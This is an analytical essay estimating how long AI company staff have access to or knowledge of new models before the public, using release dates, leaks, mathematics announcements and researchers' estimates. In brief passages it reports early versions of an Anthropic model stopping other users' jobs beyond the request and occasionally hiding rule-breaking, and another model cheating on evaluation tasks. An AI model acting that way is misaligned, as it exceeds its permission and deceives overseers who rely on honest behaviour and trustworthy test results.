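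Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy and a report on the risks from its models on the same day. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6. Even outsiders who read it carefully would not have learned that Anthropic's staff were about to start using a much stronger model.

Opus 4.6 had been on sale since 5 February. For the 19 days until Mythos Preview arrived, the best Claude model that most staff could use was apparently one that anyone could buy. The access lead can therefore fall close to zero after a release and jump when staff get the next model.

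Staff using Mythos Preview soon found problems that the tests had missed. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs for every user. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents and acknowledged that the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour. It changed the training several times in response and found that the final version was much improved.

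The model that partners received in April therefore differed slightly from the one staff had started using in February. An employee's first impressions would have been reasonably accurate about its abilities, but probably too pessimistic about its behaviour. Some pilot users outside Anthropic also had the earlier versions.

On 26 March, 30 days after staff got access, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left draft blog posts about Claude Mythos in an unsecured data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model and called it a "step change" in capabilities. Staff therefore had a 30-day lead over the public on the model's existence and Anthropic's general opinion of it, and a 42-day lead on the detailed test results, which Anthropic published in the system card on 7 April.

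During those 12 days, outside forecasters had to decide how much of the leak to believe, since it contained Anthropic's own description of a product it was preparing to launch. Anthropic's staff could check that description against their own work.

The limited release, called Project Glasswing, also began on 7 April. More than 40 organisations got access, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and the number grew to about 200 by early June. Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised users gained access on the first day. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff were already using the model heavily for coding and generating data by April.

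Mythos Preview was a bigger jump than most new models, so staff learned more in this case than they would from the 1.6 ECI points that the industry usually gains in six weeks.

### Did the public ever get Mythos?

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, though some coverage could suggest otherwise. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reported the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June. The headline is accurate, but "Mythos-class" describes a level of capability, not a particular model.

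Three models matter here, and two of them share the same weights:

| Model | First offered | Relation to the others | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | an earlier model | Glasswing partners |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | same weights as Fable 5 | Glasswing partners at first |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | same weights as Mythos 5, with more safeguards | anyone |

In its system card for the June models, Anthropic calls them two configurations of "a new large language model". Its launch announcement offered Mythos 5 to existing partners as an upgrade from Mythos Preview at less than half the price, with similar or somewhat better performance expected in most cases. Estimates reported by the Financial Times also point to different models, with about 8 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) for Mythos and 5 trillion for Fable 5.

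Whether the public got Mythos 5 depends partly on whether Fable 5 counts as the same model. Fable 5 was publicly available and has the same weights, but its safeguards can switch users to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that more than 95% of sessions never triggered those safeguards. In those sessions, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. For most biology and cybersecurity work, however, the public still got Opus 4.8. US government restrictions also made Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June until 1 July.

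The 105 days from 24 February to 9 June run from staff use of one model to the sale of another, so they don't measure an access lead. They are better understood as an upper limit on the frontier lead, at least outside the areas that the safeguards cover, because a rival could have sold an equally capable model before Anthropic did. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so on any task where it matched Mythos Preview, the frontier lead was at most 58 days.

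For most of those 105 days, outsiders could read the system card and reports from partners. A forecaster who trusted these sources could learn that such a model was possible without waiting for Fable 5.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the opening of the system card gives the date when staff first used Fable 5's own weights. Anthropic announced on 28 May that it expected to offer Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks, and companies such as Stripe tested Fable 5 before the launch, so staff probably had it by late May, if not well before. But they had already been using Mythos Preview for three months, so a slightly stronger and much cheaper version would have changed their forecasts less than Mythos Preview did.

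### Other recent Claude models

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects passages showing that Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before release. Anthropic gave staff several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 during late training, and more staff adopted the model over time. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic mentioned only "substantial" internal use. The passages contain no dates, so they show that staff had early access but not whether it began two weeks or three months before release.

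They also show why a single start date can be hard to define. If 50 people try a checkpoint in one week and most of the company uses a better one a month later, either date could count as the start. The earlier date is better for finding out when anyone knew what the model could do, and the later one for judging what typical employees knew.

Staff already had Mythos Preview when Opus 4.7 came out in April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Staff can already be using a stronger model when a new public release gives the impression that outsiders have caught up.

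The best evidence for Fable 5.1 is the June 2026 knowledge cutoff listed in Anthropic's system card. Treating this cutoff as an upper limit, as with OpenAI's models, gives a gap of at most 92 days.

The same method gives a rough history for Claude. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 with training data up to August 2023, a gap of six to seven months. The gap was less than three months for the first 3.5 Sonnet and for Claude 4, which was released in May 2025 with data up to March. Fable 5.1's gap is about the same. These gaps are only upper limits, but they suggest that the time from data cutoff to release fell in 2024 and then stayed roughly level.

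Fable 5.2 has no start date either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before the release on 9 November, the model helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Staff evidently had time for serious projects, but at that speed the model could have produced even an impressive list of results in a few weeks.

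Anthropic probably had a finished Fable 5.2 for no more than roughly 69 days before releasing it. Fable 5.1 came out 69 days before 5.2, and Anthropic would have had little reason to launch it if 5.2 was already finished. An early checkpoint of 5.2 may have existed before then, since companies can train one version while they prepare another for sale.

Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic again kept the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, for authorised organisations.

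### Gemini Ultra: between two and nine months

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Gemini unusually early, at the company's developer conference on 10 May 2023, and said the model was still in training. This gives an earliest date for the end of pretraining, which most later Gemini models lack.

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini 1.0 in three sizes and published test results for all of them. It put the middle size, Pro, straight into its chatbot, Bard. It gave the largest, Ultra, only to selected customers, developers and safety experts while it finished safety checks and did more fine-tuning. Subscribers could use Ultra from 8 February 2024.

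The public got Ultra 64 days after Google announced it. Staff had it before the announcement, because Google had to test the model before it could publish results. The gap between staff and public access was at most 274 days, counting from the day Pichai described Gemini as still in training. It could have been much shorter than GPT-4's or somewhat longer.

Press reports from autumn 2023 don't narrow this range. The Information reported in September that Google had given a small group of companies an early version of Gemini, but not the largest one in development. The report shows that some outsiders had a smaller Gemini about 12 weeks before Google launched Pro, but it isn't evidence that Ultra was ready.

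After 6 December, Google's staff knew little about Ultra's general abilities that the public didn't. They still knew more about how well it worked in practice, which mattered because Google's published scores were only slightly better than GPT-4's on many tests. Even staff who had a long early look at Ultra would mostly have learned that Google had caught up with what the public could already buy from OpenAI.

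### Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and announced general availability on 17 June. The "general availability" label concerned Google's promises to business customers, and ordinary users had been using the model since March. Counting to June would therefore overstate the lead of Google's staff by 12 weeks.

Visitors to LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models, had also used Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google announced it, although they could only guess which company had made it. LMArena confirmed after the launch that it had tested the model under the name "nebula".

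Gemini 3 Pro probably appeared on LMArena before Google released it on 18 November 2025. In October, LMArena users noticed two strong models called "lithiumflow" and "orionmist", and many took them for versions of Gemini 3. If they were right, Google had a working version at least 18 days before release, or 48 if the models appeared at the start of October.

The data cutoff doesn't help date Gemini 3 Pro. Google lists January 2025, the same month as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would put the upper limit on staff's head start at more than ten months. But the model card describes Gemini 3 Pro as a new model, not a modified version of an older one, so Google may have trained it on a collection of text that it had stopped updating. The cutoff therefore doesn't show that staff were using Gemini 3 in early 2025.

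Google has not published the dates when its staff began using the Gemini 3.5 models or Gemini 4. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Releases that close together make it less likely that Google held each model for long before release, but it may have developed several side by side and held them all for months.

Only selected users could try Gemini 4 Carbon when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of model capability on 28 October 2026, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The index doesn't use ECI points, so the nine-point gap can't be converted into months at 14 points a year. Outsiders knew from that day roughly how good Carbon was on standard tests, while Google's staff and the selected users could keep learning how well it did real work.

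### How far off can the proxies be?

The real start date for Mythos Preview is known, so the model can be used to check methods that rely on public signs. Its limited release came 42 days after that date but only 12 days after the first public sign, the leak on 26 March. Without the leak, the first sign would have been the announcement itself, and the gap would have appeared to be zero.

The 18-day figure for Gemini 3 Pro could be too low by a similar amount or more. Companies usually put anonymous models on public sites to see how people like them, which makes most sense when a model is nearly ready for sale. Such a test can show that a model existed on a certain day, but not how long staff had been using it or whether the company later released that same version.

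Data cutoffs err in the other direction, as they did for OpenAI's models. Some companies also define the cutoff as the last month with any training data, while others use the last month that the data covers well. If a company switched definitions, its lead could appear to change.

An announcement that a model is in training can also mislead if the company starts over or gives the name to a different model. Pichai's remark about Gemini is useful mainly because Google released Ultra within nine months. If Google had taken two years, the remark would be almost no help in estimating when staff had a model worth testing.

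Where both kinds of evidence exist, they can give a range for how long staff had a model before the public did, as they do for Gemini Ultra. For Google's newer models, the range is too wide to compare its staff's lead with that of Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff. A Google employee could determine the lead by checking when a model first appeared in the company's internal tools. Anthropic published that date for Mythos Preview.

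## What unreleased models have shown in public

Companies sometimes announce what a model can do long before they sell it. The announcement ends the staff's information lead but not their access lead. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview was one example. Most others come from mathematics and cryptography, where a single result can be impressive enough to announce without a product.

### The 2025 olympiad model

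On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model solved the first five of the six problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). OpenAI said it had used only general-purpose techniques. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-level result on 21 July, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

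Altman warned that although GPT-5 was coming soon, OpenAI didn't plan to release a model this good at mathematics "for many months". A commenter on Redwood Research's blog took this to mean that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, used the mathematics model as an example of advanced systems that stay hidden inside companies. The public couldn't use the model, but OpenAI's staff can have known its score for at most four days before everyone else, because contestants sat the exam on 15 and 16 July.

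They did have earlier signs that the training was working. Alexander Wei, a member of the olympiad team, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the final sprint took a couple of months. In his first week at OpenAI, he thought a gold medal in 2025 was really unlikely. Someone watching the sprint could have changed their mind about the gold medal in May or June, while outsiders had to wait until July.

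When the public first got a model of this level depends on how much help the model is allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already on sale in July 2025, scored well below a bronze medal when testers gave it only the problems. Within days, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got it to solve five of the six problems by making it repeatedly check and correct its own proofs, though at first they gave it hints on two of them. On 1 August, Google gave its highest-paying subscribers a faster version of its olympiad model that reached only bronze level.

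DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek published on 27 November, was probably the first released model whose developer reported a gold-level score. It too relied on many rounds of checking its own proofs, and by then solutions to the problems had been online for months. The frontier lead was therefore about 131 days measured against DeepSeek's model, or close to zero if Huang and Yang's method counts.

### The mathematical results of 2026

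In 2026 the announcements moved from exam problems to open research problems. The table's last column gives the first released model that seems to be at the same level, as of 5 December.

| Announced | Result | How long staff had known | Released model of that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance disproof (OpenAI) | unknown | probably GPT-6 Astra, after 106 days |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science (OpenAI) | unknown | GPT-6 Astra, after 33 days |
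| 8 September | Navier–Stokes solution (OpenAI) | 3 days | none confirmed |
| 6 October | 722 mathematics papers (OpenAI) | up to 5 weeks | none confirmed |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | 5 days | none confirmed |
| 5 December | Weaknesses in cryptography (both) | undisclosed | impossible to tell |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than n, as n raised to a power that approaches 1. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. The mathematician Will Sawin refined them to give at least n^1.014 pairs for infinitely many values of n.

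OpenAI (2026) described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. It published a shortened version of the model's reasoning and measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute. It didn't name the model or report how many other Erdős problems the model had failed to solve. Nine outside mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) wrote a simplified, human-checked version of the proof.

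OpenAI had good reason to ask for outside checks. In October 2025 its vice president of science, Kevin Weil, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, despite his early access to OpenAI's models and the fact that GPT-5 was already public. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

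Bloom called the ten results from Astra "big news" and ranked them ahead of the unit distance disproof. His assessment is the main reason to think GPT-6 Astra had reached the May model's level by its release on 3 September. This isn't conclusive, because he judged the results, not how hard they were for an AI to find. The results also came from an internal version of Astra, which may differ from the one on sale, as happened with o3.

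OpenAI's staff already had a stronger model when the company released Astra. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new internal model on 28 August and set it to work on famous open problems on 1 September, two days before Astra's release. OpenAI called the new model "significantly more capable" than Astra.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 5 September, the model's agents (copies working together with tools) showed that it can, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents.

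The agents also had human help. OpenAI's researchers gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem. When some agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved others off the remaining problems, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, three days after the agents finished.

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger set of results from the same internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) puts the total at 722 papers. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*,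 2026), so they needed much less steering than the Navier–Stokes result.

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, could be a finished version of it, which would make the access lead 77 days, counted from 1 September. However, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) still described the model behind the October results as unreleased on 24 November. If she was right, the lead had reached 84 days by then and was still growing.

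### Anthropic and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the share of the other zeros known to lie on that line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that staff had asked it to try the full hypothesis and, after a failed run, told it to "believe in yourself". Anthropic didn't expect the techniques behind the result to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

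The proof came 14 weeks later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude late on Sunday 15 November and announced it on Friday the 20th. The proof may not use the August techniques, so Anthropic's expectation could still have been correct. But little in the August announcement suggests the company expected a proof by November.

Part of the five-day wait was probably for commercial reasons. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported that Alpöge had asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to go public on the Thursday. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reported that Alpöge called the timing of his announcement "horrible" but said he couldn't bear to wait longer.

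Alpöge published a four-page explanation and millions of lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. He had not yet written a formal paper, and his work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The public learned much less about the model than about the proof. Mills described the model only as an unreleased "research" version of Claude, and people outside Anthropic still don't know how much computing it used or how many attempts failed.

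Alpöge's contribution is also hard to separate from Claude's. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies he kept up for some of the way until then. Few customers could give the model that kind of help, even if they had access to it.

### Why the cryptography case is different

In July 2026, Anthropic described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains both in detail.

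The companies disclosed much less on 5 December, when the findings were more serious. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They withheld the names of the algorithms and models, their methods, and the dates of discovery. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when.

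The lead over the public was probably weeks or months here, much longer than the five days for the Riemann hypothesis. The government also had this lead, but some company staff did not, because both companies restricted access to the findings. An ordinary employee may have known little more than the public.

Outsiders can't check whether a released model has matched these results, because they don't know what it would have to find. Customers may never get the capability, because both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. The statement suggests that neither company was far ahead of the other in this field, since both made such discoveries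 within the same few months.

### What a solved problem measures

The Navier–Stokes solution shows that on 5 September 2026 OpenAI had a system at least good enough to find that proof, given the computing and guidance it received. Measuring the lead in months also requires the date when a released system first became equally good. That date is hard to find for open problems because later models can read a published proof or train on it, so solving the same problem again is weak evidence that they are equally good. The olympiad is easier to use because it has new problems every year.

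Results also depend on how much computing a model uses. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) on Navier–Stokes, roughly 4,200 times the 31 million Claude used for the August result on the Riemann zeros. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the Navier–Stokes effort would cost about $1.3 million. If no outsider gets a similar result from a released model, it may be because nobody has spent that much trying.

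The October results are better evidence about the model itself. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which a subscriber could afford. If a released model can't produce similar results with three hours of thinking on each, the difference is probably in the model.

Generalising from mathematics to other work is also risky, because proofs can be checked automatically and most office work can't. Automatic checking suits the trial-and-error training behind recent progress. OpenAI's best counterargument is that its model was not built for mathematics, so whatever improved its proofs should have improved other skills too. When it announced the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI reported "unprecedented performance" on its benchmarks in general but gave no scores. The model has probably improved at other work, but the gain may be much smaller than in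 mathematics.

Companies also choose what to announce. OpenAI tested a model still in training on First Proof, a set of research-level problems posed by mathematicians. Its staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry and picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. Willison (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had not said how many problems Astra had worked on without solving. When Epoch AI announced its own test based on Erdős problems, it complained more broadly that the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how they got them.

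OpenAI disclosed more in October. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the 4,000 it tried. That rate is remarkable for research problems, but it gives a different impression from a list of 722 papers. It also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, so it isn't a success rate for open problems in general.

### What insiders still know

When a company announces results within days of getting them, its staff learn the main findings only slightly before the public, but they still know more about details such as cost. OpenAI reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison understood this as up to $2,000 for each solution, which would make the total up to ten times as high. Anyone at OpenAI with access to the records could have checked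 which figure was right.

Staff also see a model's failures, so inside information can lead them to longer timelines as well as shorter ones. Someone who read only the August announcement might have concluded that Astra could solve most open problems for a small sum, but an insider who had watched it fail on many other problems would have been less impressed.

The breadth of a model's abilities probably matters most for timelines. On 9 September, everyone knew that OpenAI had a model that could solve a Millennium Prize problem. Its staff could also find out whether the same model could do a week of ordinary software work without supervision, which is better evidence of how close the Automated Coder is. They could see how fast the model was improving too, since OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version in the middle of the Navier–Stokes effort. Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased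 Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that outsiders couldn't tell how big a jump even Astra was over the models already on sale.

Staff have this advantage mostly with their own company's models. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumour came from AI-assisted work by Alpöge, an employee of a rival company, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, on a related problem about fluids without viscosity. After finishing their own proof, OpenAI's researchers contacted the pair, still believing that the two had solved Navier–Stokes.

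## Estimates by people who know staff and follow the public evidence

Dated records show how early staff got particular models, but staff also learn things that never appear in a release history. A few outside researchers who regularly talk to staff have tried to quantify their overall advantage.

### A crystal ball or a job

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, estimated how useful it would be to have the private information that an employee of a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic normally learns. For 2026, he guessed that it would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. He says this is similar to the median view of the company staff he has asked. At the current rate of progress, 2.5 months is about 2.9 ECI points.

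He was asking, though, which information would help him make AI go well, and a lot of that has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. He also counted only information, leaving out the advantage of having the newest models to work with.

Buck is also much better informed than most outsiders. He talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time, hears the rumours, and is occasionally told what seems to be an important trade secret. A job at one of those companies would teach more to someone who only reads the news than it would teach him. If rumours reach Buck a month before they reach the newspapers, for example, the figure for a newspaper reader might be 3.5 months.

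Even if the estimate is right, staff may see new models more or less than 2.5 months early. The crystal ball covers every company, while a job mostly covers one. Suppose three companies matter equally and each month of foresight is worth the same. Someone who is 7.5 months ahead on one company and level with outsiders on the other two is then about as well off as someone 2.5 months ahead on all three. But an employee also learns secrets that the crystal ball wouldn't show, because they would still be secret n months later. A job could therefore be worth 2.5 months of foresight even if staff got new models only a few weeks early.

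### Safety practice, capabilities and algorithms

Buck thinks the most important inside information is about how companies make their models safe. Staff know which alignment problems tend to come up and how their company deals with them. Outsiders know little about how companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, although one of his readers replied that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish a fair amount about it. Staff can also judge whether their colleagues would make good decisions under pressure. Very little of this would help forecast the Automated Coder, except perhaps by showing whether a company would slow down after a bad safety result.

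He ranks knowledge of capabilities second because he thinks staff no longer get it much sooner than he does. He would have liked to know about GPT-4 during the seven months before its release, and about o1 during the ten months before its release. He thinks competition now makes companies release most models soon after they finish training and testing them. Anthropic didn't plan to release Mythos, but it published the test results about a month after staff got the model, by his count, or 42 days after, by Anthropic's dates. OpenAI's September 2026 mathematics model fits his account less well because it was apparently still unreleased after 84 days, though OpenAI announced the model's main result within three days.

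Staff have also been surprised despite their early access. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

He considers secrets about algorithms and model design the least important. His main evidence is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind the best closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. If the leading companies had many powerful secrets, the gap should be larger. He acknowledges that this argument is weaker because developers of open models probably train them partly on the output of closed ones, which can help an open model score well even if its developer doesn't know how to build the original.

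He gives three exceptions where knowing a secret early would have been useful:

- People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them.
- OpenAI's staff probably knew well before others that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains.
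- OpenAI knew that reinforcement learning worked very well on models that reason in writing, the method behind o1.

All three would have helped with forecasting AI progress, so algorithms may deserve a higher rank for timelines than for making AI go well, where they come last. The secret about long tasks would have been a reason to expect slower progress, so early knowledge doesn't always favour short timelines.

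A reader who replied to Buck's post thought that companies have kept many secrets from the public, and that other companies learn far more of them than open-source developers do. The reader couldn't reconcile this with how good open models are, and wondered whether the secrets don't matter much. The reader also said that people inside a company work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed. Many such ideas fail, but the reader found them a much better guide than Twitter posts.

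Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's October 2026 assessment to avoid revealing anything that could help rival developers move faster, so it evidently believes it has secrets worth keeping. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's published conclusions moved many people towards shorter timelines, so at least some of what Anthropic's staff knew mattered to forecasters. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it.

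### Greenblatt's comparison of public and internal models

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), also of Redwood Research, made a guess about capabilities alone. At the start of April 2026, Greenblatt put the 80% time horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour and that of the best internal models at a bit below two hours. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete four times out of five.

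The ratio of the two horizons can be converted into months of progress:

gap = doubling time × log₂(internal horizon ÷ public horizon)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Both figures are for the 50% horizon, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. If "a bit over an hour" means 70 minutes and "a bit below two hours" means 110, the ratio is 1.57, or 0.65 doublings. That takes 85 days at the slower rate and 58 at the faster one, or about two to three months. Other readings of his words can't change this much, because the ratio has to be below two, which makes the gap less than one doubling.

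This is close to Buck's 2.5 months, but partly by luck, because Greenblatt soon decided that his internal figure was too low. He had known from the leak that Mythos was coming. After Anthropic published the test results, he said he would have guessed beforehand that Mythos was six or seven months of progress beyond Opus 4.6, although he hadn't written this down. His time horizons didn't reflect that belief, so converting his published figures into months would have given less than half the gap he believed in.

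He then estimated that Mythos was about eight months of progress beyond Opus 4.6, and raised his estimate of its 80% horizon to 2.5 hours and then to 3.5. METR had better evidence, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave its testers access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the report put the 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours for the best public models and probably 3 to 4 hours for the best internal ones.

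| Estimate | Public | Internal | Gap at 131 days per doubling | Gap at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, original guess | 70 minutes | 110 minutes | 2.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Greenblatt, first revision | 70 minutes | 2.5 hours | 4.7 months | 3.2 months |
| Greenblatt, second revision | 70 minutes | 3.5 hours | 6.8 months | 4.6 months |
| METR, February to March 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3 to 4 hours | 4.3 to 6.1 months | 2.9 to 4.1 months |

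The estimates in the table are less precise than they look. METR later measured an early version of Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. At the slower doubling rate, that would put it anywhere from 12 days to more than nine months of progress ahead of a public model at exactly 1.5 hours. The interval includes Greenblatt's original guess of just under two hours. He also warned that the 80% score increasingly depends on niche tasks, which are weak evidence of ability in software engineering or AI research.

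The gaps are also measured in months of *progress*, which can differ from the number of months the public waits. Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general sale, came out on 9 June, about four months after Opus 4.6. If Greenblatt was right about the size of the jump, the public got eight months of progress in four months, at least on tasks that Fable 5's safeguards didn't block. Converting a big jump into months at the usual rate of progress therefore overstates how long staff have a better model before the public does, even when it correctly measures how much better the model is.

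Repeating this comparison for newer models would be difficult because METR's tasks can't reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and Metavert reports that METR's estimates for it ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and that METR considered none of them robust. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

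### Six months, or "not that far ahead"?

Outsiders often guess that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones. That is roughly right for GPT-4 and for the size of the jump to Mythos, but too long for most recent models with known dates. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says only that companies use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release, which is vaguer but easier to defend.

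The six-month guess also doesn't account for some companies being ahead of others. Greenblatt thought it possible that Anthropic's best public models were more useful for engineering than OpenAI's best internal ones. He also thought it possible that most people at Google DeepMind were using Anthropic's models as part of a deal over computing power. Both are speculation, but if either is true, some insiders were using nothing better than what the public could buy.

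Staff have sometimes said the gap is small. In 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Fortune that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took this to mean that OpenAI was unlikely to improve its public models much soon. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, saw it as confirmation that scaling had plateaued.

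These conclusions didn't hold up for long. Simon Willison (2024) posted a fuller version of Murati's remark on 9 July. OpenAI released o1-preview 65 days later, and by then Q*, the project behind it, was at least ten months old. Murati may still have been right about OpenAI's general chat models, since o1 was much better only in some areas. But outsiders were using her remark to judge how fast AI would improve, and for that they needed to know about the reasoning work.

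She made the remark while arguing for OpenAI's strategy of releasing models gradually, which she said gave people an intuitive sense of the models' capabilities and risks. A small gap between internal and public models made that strategy look successful. She gave no number of months and named no task, so it's hard to say what would have proved her wrong.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that OpenAI had internal models that performed as well as Google's Gemini 3, at least on benchmarks (Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025)). Google had released Gemini 3 a few days earlier. Chen expected to release the OpenAI models soon, with better successors to follow. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about three weeks after the interview. If that was one of the models he meant, OpenAI's staff had access to it at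 least three weeks before the public did.

OpenAI's staff had no frontier lead once Gemini 3 came out on 18 November, because anyone could then get the same level of capability from Google. OpenAI may have reached that level before the release, but Google's staff had probably had a working version of Gemini 3 since October. A forecaster at OpenAI would have learned from the internal model mainly that OpenAI had caught up with Google.

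The same forecaster could have learned more from how OpenAI caught up. Chen said that the company had spent the previous half year strengthening its pretraining. Many outsiders had concluded from GPT-4.5 that pretraining was running out of gains, so staff who saw this work succeed may have been some months ahead of the public on that question. Chen had reason to sound confident just after a rival's launch, but GPT-5.2 did follow within weeks.

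### What a single employee can see

Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had about 300 research projects and 500 researchers. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, review and rank all the projects in a large spreadsheet. A researcher on one project presumably knows little about most of the others, since even the two people in charge need a spreadsheet to keep track. Chen also said that OpenAI uses more of its computing power for exploratory research than for training the models it releases. An employee can therefore have used every internal model and still not know about much of the work that will shape the next one.

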